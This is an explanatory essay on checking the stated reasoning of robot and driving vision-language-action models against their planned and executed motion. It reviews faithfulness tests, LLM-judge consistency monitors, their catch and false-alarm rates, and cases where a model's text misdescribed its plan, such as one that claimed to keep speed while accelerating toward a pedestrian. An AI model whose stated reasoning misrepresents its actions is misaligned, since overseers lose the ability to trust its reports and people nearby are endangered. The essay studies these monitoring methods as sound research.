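# Does watching what a robot does help to verify its reasoning?

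## What is there to verify, and what can an observer see?

Some robot arms and self-driving cars now run on neural networks that write a short plan or reason in ordinary language before the machine moves. Developers present this text as an explanation of the movement that follows. Observers can watch the movement and compare it with the text.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, give a small case of such a comparison. A simulated robot arm had the task of putting alphabet soup and butter in a basket. Its model wrote that it now needed to pick up the soup. Then the gripper closed on the cream cheese. (Wu and colleagues use the case to introduce a method for screening actions before the arm carries them out.)

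People can draw two opposed lessons from this. One is that a robot's motion is public evidence for testing its words. A model can easily produce a sentence about a plan, but observers can see the arm grasp the cream cheese, and anyone who has the sentence can compare it with the grasp and find any contradiction. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) builds on this idea for cars. It treats a driving model's text as a "candidate specification", a description of the manoeuvre that a program can compare with the path the model has planned.

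However, a motion can fit many intentions, and the evidence may arrive too late. An observer who sees the same reach without the robot's stated reasoning can't tell whether the robot has confused two packages, is moving the cream cheese aside to get at the soup, or is repeating a movement from training in which something useful stood in that spot. This problem, where the same observed motion fits several goals or reasons, is called underdetermination. It usually shrinks as the motion continues, and roboticists use the word legibility for how early and how surely an observer can infer a robot's goal from its motion. But the evidence about the grasp is complete only when the gripper has closed. On a tabletop, the delay is a few seconds. A car that has begun to turn across an oncoming lane can do irreversible harm before anyone has finished comparing its path with its stated reasoning.

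### How one model produces text and movement

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. An action may be a small change in the position of a robot arm's hand, or an acceleration and a degree of turn for a car. Engineers train a VLA largely by imitation. They collect recorded demonstrations of a task and adjust the network until it assigns a high probability to the recorded actions.

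A reasoning VLA also writes text about the scene and its plan before it outputs an action. This text is its stated reasoning, which most papers call chain-of-thought. In the model that Wu and colleagues trained, the text always lists all the steps of the task, the steps already done, and the step to do now. One network handles both writing and acting. It can output one marker to start writing text, or another to start a component that generates movements. The arm then acts on the latest text until the network switches back to writing.

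The arrangement fits in one line. Let *x* stand for everything the model receives (images, its own recent motion, the instruction), *c* for the text and *a* for the action. Then

p(c, a | x) = p(c | x) · p(a | c, x)

The model draws a text *c* given its inputs *x*, and then an action *a* given both, so p(c, a | x) = p(c | x) p(a | c, x). Because the last factor includes *x*, the model can choose its action from the inputs alone. The equation therefore holds both for a network that follows its text exactly and for one whose actions ignore the text, so that p(a | c, x) = p(a | x) for every *c*.

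A network trained by imitation can also ignore its text, because it can copy the demonstrator perfectly without it when the picture and the instruction already settle what the demonstrator did. The text in the training data is also written by onlookers. Wu and colleagues had Gemini, Google's multimodal model, watch a video of each demonstration and write down the steps afterwards. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) used human annotators and GPT-5 to write the text for its driving model. They identified possible causes in the two seconds before a driving decision, used the following six seconds to see what the driver decided, and wrote a sentence linking the two. A reasoning VLA therefore learns to imitate descriptions of somebody else's movement, which may be accurate but don't record how the network itself will arrive at an action.

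Hindsight probably also has the opposite effect. The annotator knows which way the driver went, so when the scene allowed several manoeuvres, the annotator's sentence reveals which one the driver chose, and a network that attends to the sentence will imitate the driver better. It is hard to guess from the training recipe which effect is stronger in a given model.

### Two ways of connecting them

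Alpamayo-R1 processes camera images first, then the car's recent motion, then the reasoning, and finally the planned trajectory. A planned trajectory is the sequence of future positions or arm movements that a model outputs before the robot carries out any of it. Alpamayo-R1's trajectory has 64 points a tenth of a second apart, which cover a little over six seconds of driving. The model computes them from one acceleration and one curvature per point. A separate decoder generates these 128 numbers by starting from random noise and refining it in ten steps. At every step, it attends to stored internal features of the images, the recent motion and the reasoning text. The reasoning can therefore influence the trajectory, but the images can also influence it directly.

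Yu and colleagues reproduce a typical sentence from Alpamayo 1.5, a later model of the same design: "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red." Nobody could work out the action's 128 numbers from that sentence, because it leaves out how far away the light is, how fast the car is going and how the road bends. Even if a model of this kind acted on its text, it would have to get most of the detail from the images, so the question is whether the text determines the part of the action that it mentions.

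*ORION* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) connects text and movement differently. Its language model first answers questions about the scene, the objects that matter and what the car should do. A last prompt then makes the model produce a single planning token, whose internal representation (a list of numbers) combines features of the present scene, features kept from earlier moments, the questions and the generated answers. The planner builds the trajectory from that token alone, without receiving the answers as text. The answers could influence the token strongly or hardly at all, and a person cannot tell which by reading them.

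*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain that would guarantee that a model acts on its stated reasoning. The observation produces a scene description, the description produces a justification, the justification produces a decision, and the decision alone produces the trajectory. If someone replaced the decision "lane keeping" with "turn right", the vehicle would then have to turn right, because the image could affect the trajectory only through the decision. In both Alpamayo and ORION, the image can bypass the decision, through the decoder in Alpamayo and through the planning token in ORION.

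A model's wiring therefore doesn't settle whether its reasoning text affects its actions, and experiments have given conflicting results. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that replacing the reasoning text shifted Alpamayo 1.5's trajectories in the direction the new text implied, while ORION's shifted regardless of what the text meant. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) found only weak coupling in four driving models, including Alpamayo 1.5. Results conflict even for a single robot-arm model, DeepThinkVLA. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports 89% success with correct text and 90% with gibberish. But in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), after a corrupted instruction lowered the success rate, correct text raised it by 47.8 percentage points.

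### What there is to observe

Between the model's first word and the end of the task, four different things could serve as evidence.

| | In the soup case | In a car | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reasoning | The sentence about picking up the soup | The sentence about the red light | The operator, who may log it |
| Planned trajectory | The series of hand movements the model outputs | The 64 future points | The operator, who may log it |
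| Executed motion | The gripper travels and closes | The car brakes or keeps going | The operator and any bystander |
| Outcome | Which package ends up in the basket | Where the car comes to rest, and whether it hit anything | The operator and any bystander |

Executed motion is what the robot physically does. It can differ from the planned trajectory because another layer of software sits between them. *Alpamayo-R1* notes that a vehicle's low-level controllers typically smooth the trajectory they receive, and in the simulator that Nguyen and colleagues used, a controller turned ORION's planned points into throttle, steering and brake commands. A car that replans several times within six seconds also drives only the first part of each plan. Even the right motion may not produce the intended outcome. For example, a gripper may close on the right can but let it slip.

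Yu and colleagues compare the text with the planned trajectory, while Wu and colleagues compare it with the physical result of the movements, as their simulator predicts it. If an arm's plan leads straight to the soup but the arm then drops the soup, it passes the first check and fails the second. The planned trajectory has a large advantage as evidence because it exists before anything has moved. A monitor, meaning a program or person that checks the robot's outputs while it runs and can raise an alarm, could in principle use it to stop a bad action.

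A bystander can see what a robot does but can't check it against the robot's written reasoning without the operator's logs. Somebody standing at the table would see the gripper take the cream cheese without knowing that this contradicted a sentence in that reasoning. How much a passer-by, an accident investigator or a regulator can verify therefore depends on whether the operator kept the text and hands it over.

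### Three questions about the same sentence

Verifying a robot's reasoning can mean checking any of three things. Grounding is whether the stated reasoning's claims about the scene are true. Consistency is whether the planned trajectory or the executed motion matches what the stated reasoning describes. Causal faithfulness is whether the stated reasoning helped produce the action, so that changing the reasoning would change the action to match. Small changes to the soup case show that each can fail while the other two hold.

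The case fails on consistency because the soup was there and the task called for it, yet the gripper went elsewhere. The text may still have influenced the movement. If the arm always landed ten centimetres to the left of the object named in the text, changing "soup" to "butter" would shift the reach by exactly the distance between the two, but the gripper would close on the wrong thing each time.

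Suppose the model instead writes that the soup is in the small white package, and this sentence causes the gripper to take that package, which holds cream cheese. The action matches the text and was caused by it, and the only error is the text's claim about where the soup is. A bystander would see the same thing as in the original case.

Grounding and consistency can both hold even when the text has no effect on the action. Suppose the text names the soup, the soup is on the table, and the gripper lifts it. An engineer then replaces the text with a sentence about the butter and changes nothing else. The arm reaches for the soup again, because it was following the instruction all along. This is the most awkward of the three failures, since the recording of the original run looks like a complete success.

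The driving examples of Yu and colleagues include failures of both grounding and consistency. In one, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it should keep its distance from a vehicle directly ahead in its lane, but the vehicle was in the next lane. In another, their monitor flagged a trajectory that turned left into the kerb. The annotators judged whether the text was true and sensible without looking at the trajectory, so that a good trajectory would not lead them to accept a false statement.

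Foutter and colleagues would object to the example of the arm that always misses to the left, because in their formal account a causally faithful model is always consistent. But their proof assumes that every stage carries out the meaning of the stage before it, and an arm with a constant error breaks that assumption at the last stage. For models with poor motor control, a mismatch between words and motion is therefore weaker evidence that the words are unfaithful than the proof suggests. They also state explicitly that a consistent model may not be faithful, since it can write text that matches its action perfectly and still compute the action along a path that bypasses the text.

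Causal faithfulness is also easy to confuse with correctly naming the cause of an action. Manalu and colleagues take the example of a car whose model writes that a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk and that it will therefore slow down. They call this a "double promise" that both the stated reason and the pedestrian contributed to the slowing. But the image of the pedestrian might produce the sentence and the braking separately, in which case the sentence would name the true cause of the braking without contributing to it. That would be enough for an investigator who wants to know why the car braked, but an engineer could not correct the car by editing its text.

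The two promises need different experiments. To test the effect of the pedestrian, Manalu and colleagues erase it from the camera frames and have the model write its reasoning and plan again. To test the effect of the sentence, they replace the stated reasoning, keep all other inputs fixed, and check whether the action changes. In the notation above, this intervention compares p(a | c, x) with p(a | c′, x), where c′ is the replacement text.

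Each question therefore requires different access. To check grounding, an observer needs the text and a view of the scene. To check consistency, the observer needs the text and either the plan or the motion. To check causal faithfulness, someone must be able to rerun the model with different text in place of its own. As Foutter and colleagues point out, no collection of observed texts and actions can replace that test.

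## What does comparing a robot's words with its motion catch?

When a driving model writes that it will stop for a red light, the sentence is a prediction about how the car will move over the next few seconds. If the planned trajectory still has the car travelling at 30 km/h at the end of that time, the prediction is false, regardless of how the network produced the sentence or the trajectory.

A good reason to watch what robots do is that a car's motion can contradict the manoeuvre its model described, every time the car moves. A model could also write many things about its own workings that no public fact would ever contradict, such as how much weight it gave to a pedestrian. The manoeuvre is also the part of the output that can injure someone. If a model described one manoeuvre and planned a more dangerous one, its log would contain the contradiction, so it would have to plan what it described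 to pass the comparison on every trip.

*Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) shows a simulated collision in which comparing the car's words with its planned motion would have given a warning. MindDrive, a driving VLA, was approaching a pedestrian crossing the road. In all five frames shown, its text described maintaining a slow or moderate speed, while the speeds in its planned trajectory were rising. The car hit the pedestrian 0.4 seconds after the last of these frames.

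The warning would have been hard to use, though, because it would have sounded most of the time. Across the whole benchmark, MindDrive's stated decision differed from its own plan in 83.5% of frames. How much the comparison catches depends on how often words and motion disagree when nothing is wrong, which depends heavily on the measure of disagreement.

### From a speed threshold to a judge with a map

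The simplest method uses kinematic rules, which are thresholds on speed and position. Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, accept a claimed stop if the planned trajectory ends at less than 0.5 m/s, and a claimed turn if the car moves more than a metre sideways in the stated direction. Zhang and colleagues use the same speed limit in a rule that assigns one of four decisions to any trajectory. With v₀ for the current speed and v₁ for the speed at the end of the plan, both in metres per second, the rule checks these conditions from top to bottom:

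- stop, if v₁ < 0.5
- slow down, if v₁ − v₀ < −1
- accelerate, if v₁ − v₀ > 1
- keep speed, in all other cases

Rules like these run in milliseconds, always return the same answer for the same input and are easy to inspect, but they can misjudge ordinary driving. Zhang and colleagues apply theirs to plans that cover three seconds. A car travelling at 15 m/s that brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs six seconds to stop. The rule therefore classifies its plan as "slow down" and, if the accompanying text is "stop", reports a contradiction even though the car is braking to a stop as described.

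Ambiguous wording also makes the comparison harder. Models describe the same manoeuvre as moving over, merging or getting into position for a turn, and a phrase like "maintain speed" doesn't specify how much the speed can vary. To handle this vagueness, Nguyen and colleagues assign the text and the motion each a set of plausible classes (accelerate, maintain, decelerate) and count them as aligned if the sets overlap. This avoids some false contradictions but presumably misses some real ones.

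The hardest problem is that drivers describe manoeuvres relative to the road, whereas a trajectory is a list of positions. In an example from Yu and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane," but its planned trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of a straight line along the car's initial heading. Measured from that line, the planned trajectory went the wrong way by more than the width of a lane.

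However, the lane bends to the right. The car started 0.96 metres right of the lane's centre and finished 0.54 metres left of it, so it moved 1.50 metres left within the lane. The two measurements are consistent if the bend carried the car roughly 8.1 metres to the right while the nudge took it 1.5 metres back. When Yu and colleagues gave a language model only the positions relative to the initial heading, it flagged the plan as contradicting the text, but it accepted the plan when they also gave it the car's distance from the lane centre.

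This example casts doubt on a result about Alpamayo 1.5. Manalu and colleagues took scenes in which a model's text committed it to moving left or right, and checked which side the trajectory ended on. The trajectory matched the text in only 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo 1.5, compared with 187 of 202 for AutoVLA, another driving model. Manalu and colleagues describe no correction for the curve of the road. If most of Alpamayo's statements concern nudges of a metre or so, and the road bends by several metres, the endpoint mainly depends on the bend. The trajectory would then match the text in about half the scenes even if the car carried out every nudge.

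AutoVLA's endpoints for "left" and "right" lay about seven metres apart at the median, which suggests that its text was mostly about turning at junctions, where the endpoint is a fair measure. By the endpoint method, Alpamayo-R1's text and motion agreed in 59 of 121 scenes (49%), but Mayumu and colleagues report that the same model's nudges matched its text every time. The scenes differed, but probably not enough to explain the gap between 49% and 100%.

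### DriveAlignBench

Yu and colleagues built a benchmark, DriveAlignBench, to test how well automatic monitors can make this comparison. It contains 150 pairs of a text and a planned trajectory. Alpamayo 1.5 produced the pairs in a simulator that reconstructs scenes from recordings of real drives. They were picked to cover many kinds of scene and manoeuvre, so the percentages aren't estimates for everyday traffic.

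Annotators first judged whether each of the 150 texts was reliable, meaning that its claims about the scene were true, the manoeuvre it proposed was safe, and the reason it gave made sense of the manoeuvre. They judged 100 reliable. Of the other 50, 43 made a false or unsupported claim about the scene, 7 proposed something unsafe and 6 were incoherent, with some failing on two counts. The annotators then judged whether each trajectory carried out its text. In the 100 pairs with reliable text, 26 trajectories did not.

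Yu and colleagues tested three monitors on these 100 pairs. Their rule-based monitor uses a dictionary of 200 phrases to translate the text into a list of standard actions, and uses thresholds to translate the trajectory into the same vocabulary. It then requires every stated action to appear in the trajectory in the right order. The ego-frame monitor uses a language model instead of the dictionary. The model receives the text and the car's planned position every 0.8 seconds, with speeds and accelerations, all measured relative to the car's initial position and heading. It scores each pair from 1 (contradiction) to 5 (clear agreement), and the monitor flags scores of 1 and 2.

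The lane-aware monitor gives the judge the same information plus the car's position in its lane. A program lists the routes that the map allows from the car's current position. It chooses the route with the smallest sum of squared sideways distances to the planned positions, then reports how far each planned position lies from the centre of that route's lane.

Four models served as judges. Qwen3.5-4B is a small model with open weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a large one, and Claude Opus 5.5 is a proprietary frontier model. Jev 1.14 is a proprietary model that returns a probability for each possible score instead of writing an answer.

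Yu and colleagues summarise accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of inconsistent plans that a monitor catches with the share of its flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false flags + missed cases)

The lane-aware monitor with Opus 5.5 caught 21 of the 26 inconsistent plans and wrongly flagged 4 of the 74 consistent ones, so its score is 42 / (42 + 4 + 5) = 0.82.

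| Monitor and judge | Inconsistent plans flagged (of 26) | Consistent plans flagged (of 74) | F1 | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 9 | 13 | 0.38 | 0.002 s |
| Ego-frame, Qwen3.5-4B | 22 | 28 | 0.58 | 27.2 s |
| Ego-frame, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | 16 | 0.62 | 2.9 s |
| Ego-frame, Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 0.61 | not measured |
| Ego-frame, Jev 1.14 | 21 | 28 | 0.56 | 0.09 s |
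| Lane-aware, Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 0.71 | 30.5 s |
| Lane-aware, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 0.78 | 3.8 s |
| Lane-aware, Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 0.82 | not measured |
| Lane-aware, Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.65 | 0.10 s |

A monitor that flagged all 100 plans would score 0.41, slightly more than the rule-based monitor. The judges without lane data scored higher than that, but they still falsely flagged at least 15 of the 74 consistent plans. Lane data improved every judge's score, and the small Qwen model with lane data scored higher than Opus 5.5 without it.

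Most of the gain came from fewer false flags. The lane-aware monitor corrected false flags on 21 different pairs, and on 16 of these the two ways of measuring sideways movement differed by at least a metre, as they do in the trash-bin example. Yu and colleagues also adapted the judge's scoring instructions and worked examples to the lane data, so some of the improvement may come from better instructions.

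One person labelled most of the pairs alone, so a score of 0.82 mostly measures agreement with that person's sense of what counts as, say, keeping one's distance. A second person independently labelled ten of the pairs and agreed about consistency on all ten, but on a later set of harder scenes the two agreed on only 14 of 18.

### Do the flagged plans include the dangerous ones?

A mismatch between words and motion could be harmless. If a car's text reads "change lanes" but the car stays in its lane, staying may be safer. So the annotators also judged, without reference to the text, whether each trajectory would create a hazard if the car drove it.

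In the 100 pairs with reliable text, 7 of the 26 inconsistent plans were unsafe (27%), against 2 of the 74 consistent ones (3%). The numbers are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the nine unsafe plans had been distributed at random, seven or more would have landed in the inconsistent group about once in a thousand times. However, the same annotator usually judged both the consistency and the safety of a pair, and may have marked a plan as inconsistent and unsafe simply because it looked odd.

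Every version of the lane-aware monitor flagged all seven plans that were both inconsistent and unsafe. Depending on the judge, it also flagged between 18 and 38 of the 91 safe plans. The car in this setup makes ten plans a second, so even the lower figure, about one safe plan in five, would mean roughly two false alarms per second if the same rate held on the road. The sample was deliberately varied, so it can't establish whether the rate would hold. Better judges would not remove all of the false alarms, because 19 of the 26 plans that humans called inconsistent were safe.

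The two remaining unsafe plans did what their text described. To see how common this is, Yu and colleagues searched 117 hazardous or unusual scenes and found 15 more cases that combined reliable text with an unsafe plan. Five of the 15 plans were consistent with their text. This can happen because a short sentence leaves most of the trajectory unspecified. "Nudge left" could describe passing an obstacle at a comfortable distance or scraping it. A model's plans could therefore always match its text and still be dangerous.

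Some unsafe plans also come with unreliable text. Of the 17 unsafe plans in the full set of 150 pairs, 8 are among the 50 pairs that the annotators set aside by hand before testing the monitors. A monitor in a moving car would receive the false and incoherent texts too. If the car carried out a plan based on a vehicle that wasn't there, a consistency check would pass it.

Yu and colleagues also ran two safety monitors that don't use the text. SelfOracle raises an alarm when camera images look unlike those it was trained on. One version caught three of the nine unsafe plans, and the other caught none. The second monitor raises an alarm when another road user is inside the area the car could reach within two seconds. It caught four of the unsafe plans but also flagged 33 safe ones. The consistency monitor did better than both, though Yu and colleagues acknowledge that these are simple baselines.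 The most informative comparison would be to give Opus 5.5 the trajectory and lane data without the text and ask whether the plan was dangerous, but nobody has done this. Until someone does, it is unclear how much the car's words help a capable model that already has the other data.

### Speed and repeated flags

At ten plans a second, a monitor has to check each plan within a tenth of a second to keep up. The rule-based monitor takes a fiftieth of that time. Jev 1.14 takes almost exactly a tenth of a second with lane data. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash could check about one plan in 38, and Qwen3.5-4B, running on a single graphics processor, one in 305. Both spend most of their time generating hidden reasoning before they answer. There is no timing for Opus 5.5 because Yu and colleagues used a batch service that doesn't report it. The measurements exclude the time needed to prepare the lane data, and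 those for DeepSeek and Jev include internet delay.

The judge that is fast enough to keep up wrongly flags 22 of the 74 consistent plans. The other wrongly flags only 4, but its speed is unknown. Checking every plan may be unnecessary, since each one overlaps with the next for several seconds, but a slower check may come too late to prevent harm if the danger develops quickly.

Frequent planning also offers a way to cut false alarms, because a flag caused by a quirk of one plan or judgement may be gone a tenth of a second later. Yu and colleagues tested this with the Qwen judge and lane data on the 92 pairs that had preceding plans. Requiring two flags in a row cut false alarms from 16 to 2 and raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%. It also reduced the number of inconsistent plans caught from 22 to 15, or from 88% to 60% of them. The F1 score barely changed, from 0.70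 to 0.71. Requiring three flags in a row gave lower percentages than requiring two, both for correct alarms and for inconsistent plans caught.

A stricter threshold works similarly. If the lane-aware monitor flags only plans that receive the lowest score, between 77% and 88% of its alarms are correct, but it catches only 27% to 42% of the inconsistent plans. Yu and colleagues suggest this setting for alarms with serious consequences, such as an emergency manoeuvre, and a lenient one for marking plans for later review. They tested all of this on recordings, so no alarm changed what a car did, and the results don't show that acting on alarms would make driving safer.

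### Three hundred outputs from Alpamayo-R1

Mayumu and colleagues studied the earlier Alpamayo-R1 and got a much worse result. They ran the model three times on each of 100 recorded driving clips, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the model's random choices. A program then searched the 300 texts for keywords for ten kinds of action and applied kinematic rules to the trajectories.

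Mayumu and colleagues report a mean consistency of 48.3% between the stated reasoning and the trajectory, with low consistency in 53.3% of outputs. Claims about keeping the lane or nudging matched the trajectory every time, but claims about slowing down matched in only 69.0% of cases and claims about stopping in 62.1%. In 50 of 78 mismatches, the stated plan was to brake or stop, but the car carried on. They suggest that the part of the model that generates trajectories handles sideways movement well but has no mechanism for committing to a speed.

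The rules may provide a more mundane explanation. Alpamayo-R1 plans 6.4 seconds ahead. A car travelling at 50 km/h would have to brake at an average of about 2.2 m/s² to stop in that time, so if its stated plan was to stop for a distant red light and it had begun to slow gently, its motion would be counted as contradicting the plan. The paper also gives rules for stopping, slowing and turning but none for keeping a lane, so we can't tell whether any trajectory could have failed the lane-keeping test.

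The overall figure is also hard to interpret. The mean of 48.3% is lower than each of the four rates the paper gives for particular actions, and 78 mismatches would be only 26% of 300 outputs. Mayumu and colleagues don't define the score they averaged. Texts without a recognised keyword may have scored zero, in which case the average partly measures how well the keyword list covers the model's vocabulary. Keyword matching also ignores grammar. Depending on the list, "slow down for the stop sign" could count as a plan to stop.

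They used a similar method to check grounding, and found that the text left out pedestrians in a third of the outputs they could check. But they treated any pedestrian as relevant if the person was within 30 metres ahead of or behind the car and 15 metres to either side. A one-sentence explanation of a driving decision would sensibly omit many of those people.

Mayumu and colleagues blurred the front camera images and covered a tenth of each. The trajectory changed in 97.7% of 265 usable cases and the text in 85%. They classify the cases in which both changed as faithful, and those in which only the trajectory changed as "silent failures". The most serious gap is that this classification assumes the damaged images caused the changes. Their first experiment undermines that assumption, because a new random seed alone produced different explanations in 88 of the 100 clips when the images were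 undamaged.

Most of the 85% could be noise from the seed. If three runs on a clip don't all give the same text, at least two of the three pairs of runs differ. This happened in 88% of clips, so two runs with different seeds would give different texts 59% to 88% of the time, even without blur. The paper doesn't describe resetting the seed or measuring this background rate in the blur experiment.

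In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested the same model on 1,996 clips with eight kinds of image damage. They added the missing control by resetting the seed to the same value before each run, so that only the images differed. The text changed in 17% of cases under light fog and in 53% under the heaviest noise. The other study used different image damage, so the gap between its 85% and these figures doesn't measure the effect of leaving the seed uncontrolled. The planned trajectory moved 5.3 times as far, on average, when the text changed as when it stayed the same. A change in the words can evidently be a useful sign that the plan has changed too, although Priyadershi and Frtunikj point out that damaged images could be altering both separately.

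The 48.3% and the 74% of DriveAlignBench's reliable pairs that were consistent don't show that Alpamayo 1.5 is a great improvement on Alpamayo-R1, because the two studies measured different things. Yu and colleagues removed a third of the texts before measuring consistency, while Mayumu and colleagues kept false and incoherent ones. In one study, a person who could see the road decided whether a trajectory carried out its text, and in the other, a program applied fixed thresholds. The 74% is also a share of pairs, while the 48.3% is an average of an undefined score.

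Even for one model on one benchmark, the rate of disagreement depends on the categories used to describe the motion. Zhang and colleagues found that MindDrive's text and plan disagreed in 83.5% of frames when the categories were stopping, slowing, keeping speed and accelerating. The rate was 19.8% when the only distinction was whether the car was yielding, meaning stopping or slowing.

### What a match is worth

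Suppose a car's text says that it will keep its lane, and it does. That is consistent, but it's also what the car would probably have done whatever the text said. A likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It compares how probable a match is under two hypotheses. Under the first, the text and the motion are connected, so that the car generally does what the text states. Under the second, the scene produces each of them separately and any agreement is a coincidence of two sensible outputs:

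likelihood ratio of a match = P(match | connected) / P(match | separate)

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. Suppose a connected model, one whose motion depends on its text, matches that text 95% of the time. The other 5% is clumsy execution and mistakes by the judge. Suppose also that on an empty road, a model whose motion has nothing to do with its text keeps its lane 90% of the time and moves into the left lane for no pressing reason 5% of the time.

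| | Text says "keep lane" | Text says "change to the left lane" |
|---|---|---|
| P(match, connected) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| P(match, separate) | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood ratio of a match | 1.06 | 19 |
| Probability of "connected" after a match, starting from 50% | 51% | 95% |

One match on the unusual manoeuvre does more than a long run of matches on the routine one. Ten independent matches on "keep lane" multiply to a ratio of only about 1.7. (Ten consecutive plans from the same second of driving provide even less, because they aren't independent.)

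How informative a match between words and motion is depends on how surprising the manoeuvre is in its scene, not on how rare it is overall. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj sorted their clips by the action that the model's text named, they found 14 left turns and 475 cases of following another vehicle. But at a junction where the route goes left, practically any competent planner turns left, so a match there is as uninformative as a match on an empty road. The most informative scenes allow two or more equally good manoeuvres.

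Ordinary driving has few of these. In the expert driving recordings that Zhang and colleagues used for training, the car was stopping or stationary in 37.5% of the labelled frames, and already stationary in two thirds of those. The text "stop" passes the 0.5 m/s test while the car waits at a red light, even if the text and the motion are unconnected.

DriveAlignBench has a related problem, despite its varied scenes. Of the 100 reliable texts, 61 include a decision to keep the lane. Lane changes would be better evidence, but of the 42 texts that include them among the original 150, only 16 were reliable. Alpamayo 1.5 also did poorly on yielding (3 of 8 reliable) and on accelerating to overtake (3 of 10). The model tends to get the scene wrong in these situations, so the filter removes many of the manoeuvres for which a match would be the strongest evidence.

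Even a high likelihood ratio only counts against coincidence. Showing that the text influenced the motion still takes tests that replace the text.

### What a mismatch leaves open

When a robot's words and motion disagree, the comparison alone doesn't show whether the words are wrong, the motion is wrong, or the judge misread one of them.

Zhang and colleagues could separate the first two for MindDrive because they had recordings of what an expert driver did in the same scenes. On these recordings, MindDrive's text and plan conflicted in 66.4% of frames. Only the text departed from the expert's decision in 71% of the conflicts, only the plan in 13%, and both in 16%. The text was likely wrong more often because MindDrive was trained on poor text, in which the speed decisions matched what the expert did over the next three seconds in only 40% of the labelled frames. Forcing the car to obey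 its text in these conflicts would usually have replaced a correct plan with a wrong one.

In other models, the motion may be the problem, as with the arm that always lands to the left of its target. In DriveAlignBench, the filter had already established that the text was true and that the manoeuvre it described was safe, so a real inconsistency at least meant that the plan had departed from sound text.

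The comparison is less reliable when it uses the executed motion instead of the planned trajectory. Zhang and colleagues trained a driving model, Commit2Drive, whose stated decision differed from its planned trajectory in 1.8% of frames and from the executed motion in 52.4%. They attribute the difference to re-planning, since the car makes a new decision at every step and may abandon the old one before carrying it out. Someone who compared only the text with the car's motion would conclude that the model often states one decision and follows another, when it has mostly changed its plan. The executed motion can also match the stated decision more often than the plan does. For SimLingo, another driving model, the stated decision differed from the plan in 49.3% of frames and from the executed motion in only 21.0%.

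The judge also makes mistakes. In one of Yu and colleagues' pairs, the text said "stop" and the car was creeping at 0.02 to 0.06 m/s. Qwen3.5-4B called this a contradiction because the speed never reached zero. The crude 0.5 m/s rule would have avoided that error. In another pair, the text said to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead, and the same judge faulted the car for speeding up from 9.3 to 10.2 m/s. Annotators found the plan consistent and safe. Whether the car was keeping its distance depended on what the vehicle ahead was doing, and the judge had no information about any other vehicle.

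Such errors make a mismatch weaker evidence. In the illustrative example, a mismatch on the lane change favours "separate" over "connected" by 19 to 1 (0.95 to 0.05) if the monitor flags a connected model only 5% of the time. The lane-aware monitor with Opus 5.5 came close to that rate, wrongly flagging 4 of 74 consistent plans. The ego-frame monitor with Qwen3.5-4B wrongly flagged 28 of 74, or 38%, which lowers the ratio to between 2 to 1 and 3 to 1.

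## How much does a motion reveal about the goal behind it?

A robot's written reasoning names a goal. Without the text, an observer has to infer the goal from the motion, much as people guess which of two cups somebody is reaching for before the hand gets there. They assume that people don't go further than they need to. Roboticists have turned this assumption into a formula that a program can apply to a robot.

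### Two cups on a table

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that an observer expects efficient movement. They write C for the cost of a path, which can simply be its length, and treat a path as exponentially less probable the more it costs. Suppose a robot's hand has moved from its start S to a point Q. To find how probable this first stretch would be if the hand were heading for a goal G, they take all the paths to G that begin with the stretch and divide their total probability by that of all paths to G. Nobody can add up every path, so they let the cheapest one stand in for the rest. With V_G(Q) for the cost of the cheapest path from Q to G, and P(G) for how probable the observer thought G beforehand, the result is

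P(G | path from S to Q) ∝ P(G) · exp(−[C(path from S to Q) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S)])

The term in square brackets is the extra cost, which is the cost of the hand's motion so far, plus the minimum cost of reaching the goal from there, minus the minimum cost of reaching it from the start. If cost is length multiplied by a weight *w*, a goal's probability falls exponentially with the length of the detour the hand would have made if that were the goal.

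The hand starts at (0, 0), and two cups are at (−0.1, 1) and (0.1, 1), in metres. The hand is now at (0.05, 0.5), halfway along the straight line to the right-hand cup. If it is going to that cup, it has made no detour. If it is going to the left-hand cup, it has travelled 0.502 m and has 0.522 m left, which is just under 2 cm longer than the direct path of 1.005 m. An observer who thought both cups equally probable at the start should now assign the right-hand cup a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.0195 *w*)).

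The weight is how strongly the observer expects the robot to take a short path. At a weight of 10 per metre, an extra 10 cm makes a path about 2.7 times less probable, while at 100 per metre an extra 1 cm has the same effect.

| Position of the hand | Confidence in the right-hand cup, *w* = 10 | *w* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.05, 0.5), on the straight line | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| (0.15, 0.5), on a detour to the right | 0.64 | 0.997 |

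In the first row, the motion is half over, and an observer with the lower weight has learned almost nothing. Even when the hand arrives at the right-hand cup, the formula with that weight gives only 0.88, because the other cup is 20 cm away and this observer wouldn't be very surprised by a 20 cm detour. The columns show the same motion and differ only in how the observer thinks the robot moves, and the observer can't work out from one reach which weight is right.

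### Predictable and legible motion

In the second row, the hand swings out to the right before coming back to the cup. The whole path is about 2 cm longer than the straight one, but it makes the left-hand cup a much less plausible goal, since a hand going there would already have made a 7.6 cm detour.

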